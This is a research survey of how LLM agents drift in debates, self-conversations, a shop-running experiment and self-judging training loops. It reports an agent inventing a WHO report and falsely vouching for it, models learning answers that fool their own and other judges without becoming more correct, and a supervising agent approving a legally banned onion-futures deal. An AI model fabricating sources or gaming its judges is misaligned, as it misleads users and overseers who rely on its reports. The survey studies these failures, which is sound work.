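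Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 60.3% after one turn to 55.7% after seven, with the largest loss in the second turn. For Qwen2-7B, a smaller model, it fell from 42.9% to 39.2%. When the agents kept improving a single draft without voting between turns, the losses were 2.2 and 2.4 points. These drops in accuracy are better evidence of harm than the drift rate, which leaves out debates that improved.

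The scores for "problem drift" don't quite measure whether agents wander off the subject, although the term suggests this. Becker and colleagues also tracked how close the messages stayed in meaning to the task description, and found almost no correlation between this and the change in score (0.024), so a group can lose a right answer while still discussing the task.

The check on a newer model, GPT-5 mini, is hard to interpret. In 209 of 355 MMLU-Pro debates the final score was lower than the first, and no debate kept a high score throughout. If answers were scored 1 or 0, that would mean no group kept a right answer for all seven turns, and a scoring fault seems more likely.

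### An invented report wins the vote

In another transcript, a group abandons the right answer while its arguments appear to improve. The agents had to choose, from ten options, the percentage of Chinese children aged 13 to 15 who had been in a physical fight at school in the past year, as of 2015. The right answer was 19%. The agents had the roles of a statistician, a global health researcher and a data analyst at the World Health Organization (WHO).

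The group had reached 19% by ruling out implausible options and considering general trends. In the second turn, the researcher cited a 2015 report from a WHO survey in China that supposedly gave 29%, but no such report exists for that year. The analyst could not look it up, but it switched to 29% and said that, as a WHO analyst, it could confirm the source was reliable. The group still voted for 19% at the end of the turn.

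In the next turn, the statistician reviewed the new "data", mentioned that the analyst had vouched for it, and moved to 29%. The researcher endorsed its own figure again. The analyst then took the agreement of all three as more reason to be confident, and the group voted for 29%.

The agents were all repeating the same invented citation, but each repetition looked like support from another expert. The assigned roles probably made this worse, since Hu and Qu found that models abandon correct answers more often when a panel of experts appears to make the false claim.

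### What the human readers found

Three doctoral students and five research assistants who work on language processing read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt contained the three messages from the turn in which the score fell and the three messages before that turn. The readers could give an excerpt several labels. They marked 35% of the excerpts for lack of progress, such as repetition and circular argument; 26% for low-quality feedback, which includes both excessive criticism and excessive agreement; and 25% for lack of clarity, which includes overanalysis and trivial changes. They marked 21% for ignoring the task's instructions and 16% for gaps in knowledge, which includes the invented WHO report.

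Becker and colleagues point out that lack of progress cannot lower a score by itself, because the score changes only if the answer does. They suggest that agents with nothing left to add propose small edits that make the answer worse. This is plausible, but the readers saw no debates that had stayed on course, which may be just as repetitive. Only one person read each excerpt, so the study could not measure how much readers would agree. For 29 of the 170 excerpts, the reader either saw no drift or found no label that fitted, which again suggests that the score sometimes falls when little has gone wrong.

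### Recovery with and without help

On every task, fewer than half of the drifting debates recovered unaided. Becker and colleagues attribute low recovery to complex reasoning and to tasks with many acceptable wordings. Complexity explains the figures poorly, because groups recovered in 39.1% of drifting debates on algebra, and the low figure for StrategyQA comes from only about 22 drifting debates per run. On the writing tasks, the scoring may again be partly responsible. A translation that happens to match the reference scores unusually high, and agents that reword it are unlikely to return to the same wording.

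DRIFTJudge detects drift by giving a language model the question and the group's answers from the previous and current turns, then prompting it to pick the better answer. If the model picks the earlier one, the system treats the debate as drifting. DRIFTPolicy then adds a message from a feedback agent, which uses a list of common faults to generate advice for the other agents on how to discuss the problem better. A simpler alternative, Regenerate, discards the turn and runs it again.

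On MMLU-Pro, the detector caught half of the falls and raised a false alarm in 8% of the other turns. Most alarms were false because falls are rare. At these rates, 1,000 turns would contain about 19 falls, and the detector would catch about 10 of them while raising about 78 false alarms. Its accuracy was 91%, lower than the roughly 98% that a program would achieve by never raising an alarm.

Without help, 36 of 373 MMLU-Pro debates drifted and did not recover. The number was about 28 with Regenerate and 25 with DRIFTPolicy, so the 31% of cases the paper describes as mitigated are 11 debates.

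The effect on accuracy was less consistent. After seven turns, the Llama agents' accuracy was 60.1% with DRIFTPolicy and 55.7% without it, but the DRIFTPolicy debates were already three points ahead after the first turn, before the policy could take effect. From the first turn to the seventh, accuracy fell by 3.1 points with DRIFTPolicy and 4.7 points without it. Stopping the ordinary debate after one turn would have given 60.3%, slightly more than seven turns with DRIFTPolicy. The policy removed nearly all of the loss for Qwen2-7B, but when the Llama agents worked on a single draft without voting, it increased the loss from 2.2 points to 4.1.

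The detector is a language model from the same family as the debaters and has no access to the right answer, so whatever persuaded them may well persuade it. In the debate about school fights, it would have had to choose between a rough estimate and a figure with an official source, with no way to tell that the source was invented. Any judge that sees only the transcript has this difficulty. The detector compares two answers without taking part in the discussion, so it is at least free of peer pressure, and this may be how it catches the falls that it does.

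*The Value of Variance*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for three warning signs in the debate itself, without a separate judge: how often an agent changes its mind, how much the agents disagree, and how uncertain the final decision is. These signs reliably flagged failing teams in its experiments. They should be less useful when agents agree confidently on an error. In the debate about fights, all three agents agreed by the last turn, so only their earlier changes of mind could have revealed the mistake.

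### When a subgoal displaces the task

Agents usually divide a longer task into steps, and the temporary subgoal of one step can come to dominate the overall goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal drift. In one example, a search agent identified the actress it needed in its first search, then ran three more searches on the same film. In another, an agent assigned to verify answers kept rejecting good ones, so checking took priority over the team's task and led to repeated rounds of needless revision.

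Shen and colleagues added a steering agent that reads the goal and the work so far, and can send advice or reject a message. To train it, they restarted tasks from an intermediate point, tried several interventions as well as no intervention, and rewarded the interventions that led to better final answers. They trained it on one collection of questions and tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks, using F1 to measure word overlap with the benchmarks' reference answers. The agents could search Wikipedia, so the loop was not closed to outside information.

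The table gives F1 for a team of five agents with different roles. Four of the benchmarks have questions that need several facts, and three have questions that need a single lookup.

| | Several facts | Single lookup | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 |
| Untrained, a quarter of turns | 37.0 | 47.3 | 41.4 |
| Untrained, every handoff | 35.0 | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| Trained, a quarter of turns | 43.9 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
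| Trained, every handoff | 46.3 | 49.8 | 47.8 |

Untrained steering at every handoff between agents lowered the team's score by nearly 16 points on the single-lookup questions, where the team needed the least help, and by less than one point on the others. It also increased the number of agent turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. Even the trained version slightly lowered scores on the simpler questions.

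F1 measures the final answer, not drift, so some of the gain may have another source. In tests with a single search agent, the steering agent was a stronger model than the one it supervised and may have improved answers simply by knowing more. But when Shen and colleagues trained the same stronger model to check finished answers, the gain was about 2 points, compared with 6.7 for steering, so advice during the work was more useful than review afterwards.

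Teams can also drift because each agent sees only part of the situation. Decisions that are reasonable for each agent gradually make the team less coordinated, which Park, Kang and Kwon call coordination drift in *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*. They add a coordinator that combines the agents' information into a shared context and guides the team's decisions.

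### Anchoring a model's internal state

A method from November 2026 tries to prevent drift before an agent writes anything. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Drift No More*, work on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token partway through the calculation. Their system, ATLAS, first runs descriptions of the task, the agent's role and the current state of the work through the model. From the resulting hidden states it extracts the main directions associated with each description, which serve as anchors. While the agent writes, ATLAS replaces each hidden state *h* with

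*h*′ = (*I* + *αK*)*h*

where *I* is the identity matrix, *K* combines the three sets of anchors and *α* sets the strength. The part of *h* that lies along an anchor direction with weight *λ* grows by a factor of 1 + *αλ*, with a limit of 15%. A part that is zero stays at zero, so the method can strengthen a fading trace of the task but cannot restore one that has vanished.

Pramanik and colleagues collected 14,832 turns from conversations among ten copies of Qwen3-8B to test whether drift is visible in hidden states. Another language model, GPT-5.5, supplied most of the labels, judging whether each turn was coherent or had drifted. In an audit of 200 turns, people agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time. The similarity between hidden states and anchors averaged about 0.80 in coherent turns and 0.43 in drifted ones. The association is strong, but it does not show that the change in hidden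 states caused the drift.

The main tests of ATLAS used benchmarks of memory and task performance. On 2,400 questions about long group conversations, a team of twelve Qwen3-8B agents scored 54.1% with ATLAS and 49.3% with the best alternative. The team still scored 52.1% without the hidden-state correction, so more than half of the advantage came from other parts of the system, such as an agent that monitors the others. Anchoring to the task alone gave 46.8%, worse than no correction.

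The method works only on models whose hidden states a developer can read and change, which rules out most commercial ones. Part of its anchor also comes from the conversation, because after each turn ATLAS adds new directions from the agents' output to its record of the current state. This helps agents keep up with decisions and corrections, but if a team accepted an invented report, the report could enter that record, and ATLAS would then pull later messages towards it.

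## Open-ended conversations between models

Unlike a translation, an open-ended conversation between two models has no reference against which researchers can measure drift. They can instead study where such conversations end and whether different openings lead to the same ending. An ending that different openings share is called an attractor, a term from the mathematics of systems that change step by step.

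### Two copies of Claude

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. The testers connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or almost empty messages. In one, a copy wrote only "[Silence]" after a folded-hands emoji, and the other replied "[Perfect stillness]".

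Anthropic reports that 90–100% of the conversations turned to philosophy, but it gives no exact figure for how many ended in spiritual themes. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and the folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5% of transcripts. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before anything turned spiritual. Even in automated safety tests that gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

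Conversations between later Claude models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results from 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. A celebratory ending, with capital letters and infinity symbols, occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from version 4.5 onwards. Between 57% and 66% of conversations for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead dwindled to single emojis. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies stayed coherent but kept returning to their inability to stop.

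A conversation can deteriorate in this way without a second model. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who repeatedly wrote only "hi". The model remarked on the pattern for about seven turns, then began telling stories or sharing fun facts, which grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to single emojis or "hi". The user contributed almost nothing, so the model must have been building on its own earlier replies.

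### Debates on questions with no answer key

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in a wider range of models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 contested topics, including zoos, the death penalty and New Year's resolutions. Each debate opened with a neutral message about its topic. In the agents' instructions, they told one agent that it believed the case in favour and the other that it believed the case against. Seven models debated copies of themselves, and they also debated one another in 17 pairings. Because of the cost, an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, and for ten turns instead of 20.

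To compare the endings, Ko and Geiping converted each response into a vector, a list of 384 numbers, using a program that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Two responses about zoos would have similar vectors simply because both discuss zoos, so Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average vector from the vector of every response on that topic. The remainder captures how a response differs from others on the same topic, for example in tone or attitude. A model's endpoint on a topic is the remainder for its final response.

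Ko and Geiping's separation score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the first model's endpoints from their own centre. They treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's endpoints occupy a separate region. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

However, the score can't fall below 1. Let *W*₁ be the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their centre, *W*₂ the same quantity for the rival, and *D* the distance between the two centres. The average squared distance between the two sets is always *W*₁ + *W*₂ + *D*², so

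score = 1 + *W*₂/*W*₁ + *D*²/*W*₁

Two models with endpoints equally scattered around the same centre would score 2. Gemini Flash has the highest score, and its three terms are about 1, 1.99 and 1.09, so almost half of its score comes from the wide scatter of GPT-4o mini's endpoints.

The published figures also allow a more direct comparison, shown in the table. The middle column gives the distance between the two centres divided by the model's typical scatter (*D*/√*W*₁). The last column gives the variance of a model's responses across topics on the last turn, divided by the variance on the first.

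| Model | Separation score | Distance between centres ÷ own scatter | Variance across topics, last turn ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.03 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.85 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.79 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.56 | 1.51 |

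For most models, the centre of their endpoints is closer to the nearest other model's centre than to a typical endpoint of their own. The difference between the two centres can still be real, because scatter in 384 dimensions seldom falls along the line between them. But for five of the eight models, debates on different topics ended further apart than they began, which doesn't fit the word "attractor", since it suggests that conversations converge.

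Another measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when endpoints tend to lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is small but higher than random labels would plausibly produce. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The comparison favours model over topic partly because Ko and Geiping had already subtracted each topic's average.

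Ko and Geiping also checked whether the endings came from the assigned roles or from chance. When both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", the models' paths still separated. Selected debates, each run three times with different random seeds, returned to similar regions. Ko and Geiping judged both results from plots. A different program for measuring the texts gave much the same pattern of models moving closer together or staying apart.

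The transcripts make the case for model-specific endings more clearly than the geometry does. Nemotron repeated slogans word for word. GPT-4.1 nano, debating phones in schools, settled into near-identical paragraphs about responsible citizenship, while GPT-4o mini praised its partner's commitment and added less and less that was new. Claude Opus 4.5 drifted from its topic to phrases such as "Stillness shared", much like the earlier Opus conversations even though it had started with a debate. (Errors from the service that ran Qwen spoiled its late turns, so its endings are less certain.)

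How these debates ended therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the topic. The endings can't be used to judge whether the agents got closer to the truth, because the topics have no answer key. Two agents that end a debate on medical marijuana by exchanging compliments may have stopped examining the question.

### Unequal pull between models

When two different models debate, Ko and Geiping measure how far each moves from its own usual ending towards its partner's. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the endpoints that the two models reach on a topic when each debates itself, and *m* the first model's endpoint in the mixed debate. Its pull towards its partner is

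pull = (*m* − *s*₁) · (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / |*s*₂ − *s*₁|²

The pull is 0 if the model has not moved in its partner's direction and 1 if it has moved the full distance. For example, suppose one model usually ends at (0, 0) on a flat map and the other at (10, 0). If the first model ends a mixed debate at (3, 4), the pull is 0.3. The pull does not measure the 4 units the model moved sideways.

When two different models debated, their final positions were 23.6% closer together, on average, than where each ended separately. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.27. It moved less than its partner in all five of its pairings, although the difference with Qwen was too small to be clear. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest pull, 0.67, but it debated only one other model, so it is too early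 to call it especially malleable.

Some pull would appear even if the models did not influence each other. If a model's debate with itself happened to end somewhere unusual, its next debate would probably end nearer its average, and that shift would often count as movement towards the partner. Models whose debates vary more in where they end may therefore look more malleable than they are.

Changes in wording also suggest that the models influence one another. Ko and Geiping used a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to rate the transcripts. By its ratings, Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with their own copies. In a debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the agents had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation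 in the same way. The spread of this habit, in this case questioning agreement, can't be scored as helpful or harmful the way conformity on a question with a right answer can.

### How a slight tendency could grow

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) argues that conversations between copies of Claude turn spiritual because a small bias accumulates. If an image generator copies its own picture hundreds of times, a slight bias in how it draws people can turn them into caricatures. Claude may similarly have a faint leaning towards warmth and spirituality, too weak to notice in an answer to a factual question. When another copy replies, it responds to that leaning and adds a little of its own.

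A simple invented model shows how this could work. Suppose each reply keeps a share *k* of the warmth in the message before it and adds a fixed amount *b*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *kx*ₜ + *b*

If *k* is less than 1, warmth settles at *b*/(1 − *k*). With *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.9, a conversation that starts neutral has a warmth of 1 after the first reply and 9.6 after the thirtieth, close to its limit of 10. If a user keeps bringing the conversation back to practical matters, so that *k* is only 0.2, the limit is 1.25. The model's own tendency is the same in both cases, but in the first its partner returns most of the warmth.

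In *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview about their research at Anthropic, Sam Bowman thought this explanation was about right, while Kyle Fish found it surprising that one theme should dominate so consistently. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that amplification should make conversations more and more manic, but they eventually become calm and almost silent. Fish agreed that the conversations pass through distinct phases instead of continuing in one direction. Collier's objection also applies to the simple model.

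The quiet phase may occur because the models have to keep talking. Bowman says that conversations on a given subject reach a natural stopping point, then turn to gratitude and finally to bliss. Since copies of Opus 4 that were free to leave did so after about seven turns, a 30-turn conversation may contain more than 20 turns of saying goodbye, and repeated farewells naturally get shorter. This explanation would also fit Mythos Preview's circular talk about being unable to stop, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4 said goodbye in spiritual language.

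Ko and Geiping's debates suggest that amplification affects style more than opinion. The average agreement rating rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few (on a scale from −1 to 1), and direct rebuttals became rarer. But when agents without assigned sides reported their views after each turn, each model settled at its own level of support instead of becoming steadily more extreme. In mixed debates with assigned sides, some models moved towards neutrality, GPT agents arguing against a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok kept a strong position throughout.

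### Paraphrases that go back and forth

When models repeatedly rewrite a text, their output can also settle into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version usually resembled the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, about a voting rule in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the rule a "safeguard" that stops the majority "dominating" the minority and a "protection" that stops it "overpowering" them. The seventh and ninth versions differed by only one word, "simple".

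They measured this with the edit distance *d*, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the result so that 0 means identical and 1 completely different. Their score for two-step cycles is

*τ* = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

where *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*. On 1,000 English sentences, *τ* was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. A text that had stopped changing altogether would score 1, so the score alone does not prove a cycle. The comparison of all 15 versions does, because texts two rounds apart were more alike than neighbouring ones.

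Paraphrasing makes such cycles more likely because it is reversible. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true, so a model that assigns high probability to two wordings can alternate between them. The experiment made this easier by generating ten candidates in each round and keeping the most probable. But cycles also appeared when the models polished a text, clarified it, or translated it back and forth.

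Neither switching at random among four prompts nor alternating among four models broke the cycle. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds, so the models seem to share some preferred wordings. Mixing models would therefore add less variety here than one might expect. The models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve meaning best, so a loop can lose variety without its content becoming less accurate.

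### Agreement as a process with two states

On average, conversations about opinions may follow a simple course even when individual exchanges are hard to predict. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personalities and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. The choices included management dilemmas and international survey questions. Each copy read the other's arguments but not the line where the other stated its decision. The analysis covered only conversations that began in disagreement, from three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

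If a pair's moves between agreement and disagreement form a Markov process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one, the share of pairs in agreement follows the fixed-point formula for self-correction, starting from zero. The chance that an agreeing pair starts to disagree replaces the harm rate, and the chance that a disagreeing pair comes to agree replaces the recovery rate. To take invented rates, if 20% of disagreeing pairs come to agree in each round and 5% of agreeing pairs start to disagree, agreement reaches 61% after five rounds and 75% after ten, and levels off at 80%. The curve would be the same whether the pairs were converging on good decisions or bad ones.

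The predictions of Simhi and colleagues differed from the measured agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the same level of agreement for every round gave an error of 12.2 points, but that baseline is easy to beat because all the conversations start in disagreement. Predictions that also used the state two rounds back were slightly more accurate, with an error of 6.3 points.

They also trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the models' hidden states that best separated agreeing turns from disagreeing ones. Within a single conversation, the classifier's reading changed direction at more than half of the turns, even though the models rarely changed their stated decisions. After a model switched to its partner's side, its hidden states took several turns to resemble those of pairs that had agreed from the start, and its replies contained more hedging.

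Models may be announcing agreement before they fully adopt the new position. But the earlier disagreement is still in the text the model is reading, which alone could make its hidden states look different. In either case, an agent's stated agreement just after it changes sides is weak evidence of a settled view.

### A shopkeeper and its supervisor

A similar drift occurred in a working business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly by giving too many discounts. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, upgraded the model and added a supervising "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash to set sales targets and impose discipline.

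Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue. One of Cash's businesslike messages gave a revenue target of $15,000 and sales so far of $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too little.

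Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had talked all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and described growth from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and replied with an "ultimate final confirmation". The language resembles the celebratory endings of the Claude conversations. These agents ran a shop with real customers and sales, but at night they may have had little except each other's messages to respond to. Anthropic eventually stopped the overnight talk with firmer instructions.

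The business improved, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks the CEO contributed little and may even have made things worse. It gives more credit to a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. This led Claudius to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, but its offers were more realistic. Claudius could also see what each item had cost, keep customer records, compare suppliers on the web and collect payment before ordering. A separate agent that designed custom merchandise also did well, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly distinct from Claudius's. Several of these changes overlapped, and staff were also getting tired of pushing for bargains, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change helped.

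Anthropic attributes many of the agents' poor decisions to their training to be helpful, which led them to treat customers more like friends. It attributes Cash's weakness as CEO to Cash and Claudius running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash called the idea brilliant and neither agent saw a problem. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash cancelled the deal.

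## Training a model on its own verdicts

Cash and Claudius both approved the onion deal, but their approval didn't change the underlying model, so it didn't make them more likely to approve the next bad idea. Some training methods let such mistakes accumulate. In one, a model answers questions and judges its own answers, and the developer then trains it to write more answers like the ones it accepted. The method is attractive because it doesn't need an answer key, which many tasks lack.

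Models usually judge answers too generously even before this training begins. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models as judges in *Do Before You Judge*, and every one marked more answers as right than actually were, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Training on such verdicts rewards some wrong answers from the first round.

### Acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a small version of this loop. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B both answered and judged questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. As judge, it was given a question and one answer, without a reference solution, and scored the answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same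 question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou kept the answer key out of training and used it only to check the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions.

The judge accepted 72% of the test answers before training and 94% after, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. Even if it accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 65% of the wrong ones before training and 92% after.

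The 20% accuracy is very low for Qwen3-4B because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning, switching off its thinking mode and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. With reasoning on, the model solves about 93% of these questions, which leaves few wrong answers for a judge to accept.

In a control experiment, Zhou used the answer key as the reward. Accuracy did not rise either, so we can't attribute the flat accuracy in the main experiment to self-judging. The model may have had little to learn from two short rounds of training in a format that prevents reasoning. The rise in acceptance, however, came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward.

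When Gemma-3-12B played both roles, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in only three of five runs, and hardly changed or fell in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% throughout. In the three runs where acceptance rose, the answers also became longer. Zhou tested two of these three runs with a Qwen judge that had not taken part in the training, and in both it accepted more of the wrong answers.

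### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and *m* the false rejection rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge accepts a share *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

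The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that *f* is 1 and *m* is 0. Therefore

gap ≤ 1 − *a*

The gap can reach 80 points at 20% accuracy, and Zhou measured 74. It could not exceed 7 points at 93%, the accuracy Qwen3-4B achieves with reasoning. Strong models on easy tasks are less exposed because they produce few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap can be largest on problems too hard to have answer keys, where developers have the most reason to use self-judging.

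Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, again with reasoning suppressed. The table gives results after training on a subset of 128 test questions, which was somewhat easier than the full set.

| Model size (parameters) | Right (%) | Accepted (%) | Gap (points) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 29.9 | 90.9 | 60.9 | 70.1 |
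| 8 billion | 33.1 | 95.1 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| 14 billion | 39.1 | 92.2 | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The largest model has the smallest gap because it made fewer mistakes, not because it judged more strictly. Dividing the gap by its largest possible value gives the lowest false acceptance rate that fits the figures, which is 76% for the smallest model and 87% for the largest.

A small gap can therefore be misleading. If a model is right 95% of the time and its judge accepts everything, the gap is only 5 points, but the judge catches none of the errors. The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out. At 50% accuracy, with both error rates at 30%, the gap is zero even though 30% of the verdicts are wrong. The limit also depends on the model's current accuracy, so it rises if training makes the model worse.

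### Picking the judge's favourite

The gap can also grow without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, this time with reasoning on, write 16 solutions to each of 120 recent programming problems and then judge them. For a single solution, the model's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. For the solution it rated highest among the 16, the gap was 59 points, although these solutions passed the tests hardly more often (29% against 27%). The gap therefore started much smaller than it had with reasoning off, though on a different task, and became large when the model selected among its own solutions.

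How much harm selection does depends on where the judge's errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an invented case with five possible outputs and a scorer that overrates two rare, poor ones. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises average true quality from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 with about eight candidates. With thousands, the worst of the overrated outputs is almost always among them and is chosen, so quality falls towards 0.10. A developer who tested the scorer on only a handful of candidates would see the improvement but not the decline.

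### Why more judges help little

A panel of different models, an obvious remedy, still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou showed these answers to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which unanimously accepted an average of 65% across three runs and 55% in the best run. Requiring unanimity is the strictest way to combine votes, but in the best run the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two barely helped.

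If the judges' mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge's readiness to accept these answers, and the overlap between their mistakes added about 8 percentage points. Training had made the answers more convincing to models that had no part in the training. After it, all three judges accepted the answers to 255 questions on which they had not all accepted the model's earlier answer. On 117 of these, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

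Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that passed the panel from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by a larger Qwen judge that was not used in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou offers a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose every answer has some degree of plausibility *s*, and judge *i* accepts it with a probability *q*ᵢ(*s*) that never falls as *s* rises. Given *s*, the judges decide independently. Suppose also that the panel's rule is monotone, meaning that one more vote to accept can never turn the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Majority and unanimity are both monotone rules. Any such panel accepts when all its members do, assuming it ever accepts anything, so

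P(panel accepts) ≥ *q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × … × *q*ₙ(*s*)

If training produces wrong answers so plausible that each judge almost always accepts them, the panel will almost always accept them too. Three judges that each independently accept such an answer 95% of the time will all accept it about 86% of the time.

Judges also tend to make the same errors because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers are convincing and each judge accepts 95% of them, while the other half are clumsy and each judge accepts 30%. Each judge then accepts 62.5% of wrong answers overall. Three judges deciding independently would all accept 44% of the wrong answers, mostly the convincing ones, compared with 24% if every wrong answer had the same 62.5% chance of being accepted.

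The argument is weakest where it assumes that all the judges respond to a single quality, which training can increase without making the answer right. A judge that runs the program can reject a persuasive answer that fails, which keeps its *q*ᵢ, and therefore the product, low. Even judges that only read the program may notice different things. On the wrong answers left after training, the correlations between pairs of Zhou's judges were only 0.29 to 0.38. The panel did help on programs by an untrained model, where the strictest judge accepted 25.7% of the wrong ones and all three together accepted 16.4%. If the judges had been independent, all three would have accepted about 7%.

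Shared errors like these are common even without a training loop. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences, for example by whether the first implies the second. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Under the formula for effective voters that Liu and colleagues applied to debate, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. In the main test, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. In two further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

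Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth and included many items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But how much people disagreed on each item explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Panels of judges seem to do better when they have something to compare the answer with. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study of such exams in which three models together came closer to the experts' marks than the best of them did alone. The judges had the full grading context, and the improvement was up to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

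### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate worked much better than adding judges. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers when prompted to recompute the answer for itself and reject the candidate if uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. It could see the candidate answer in both cases. The audit covered only 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer, but a test on all 1,319 questions with the candidate hidden gave a similar rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

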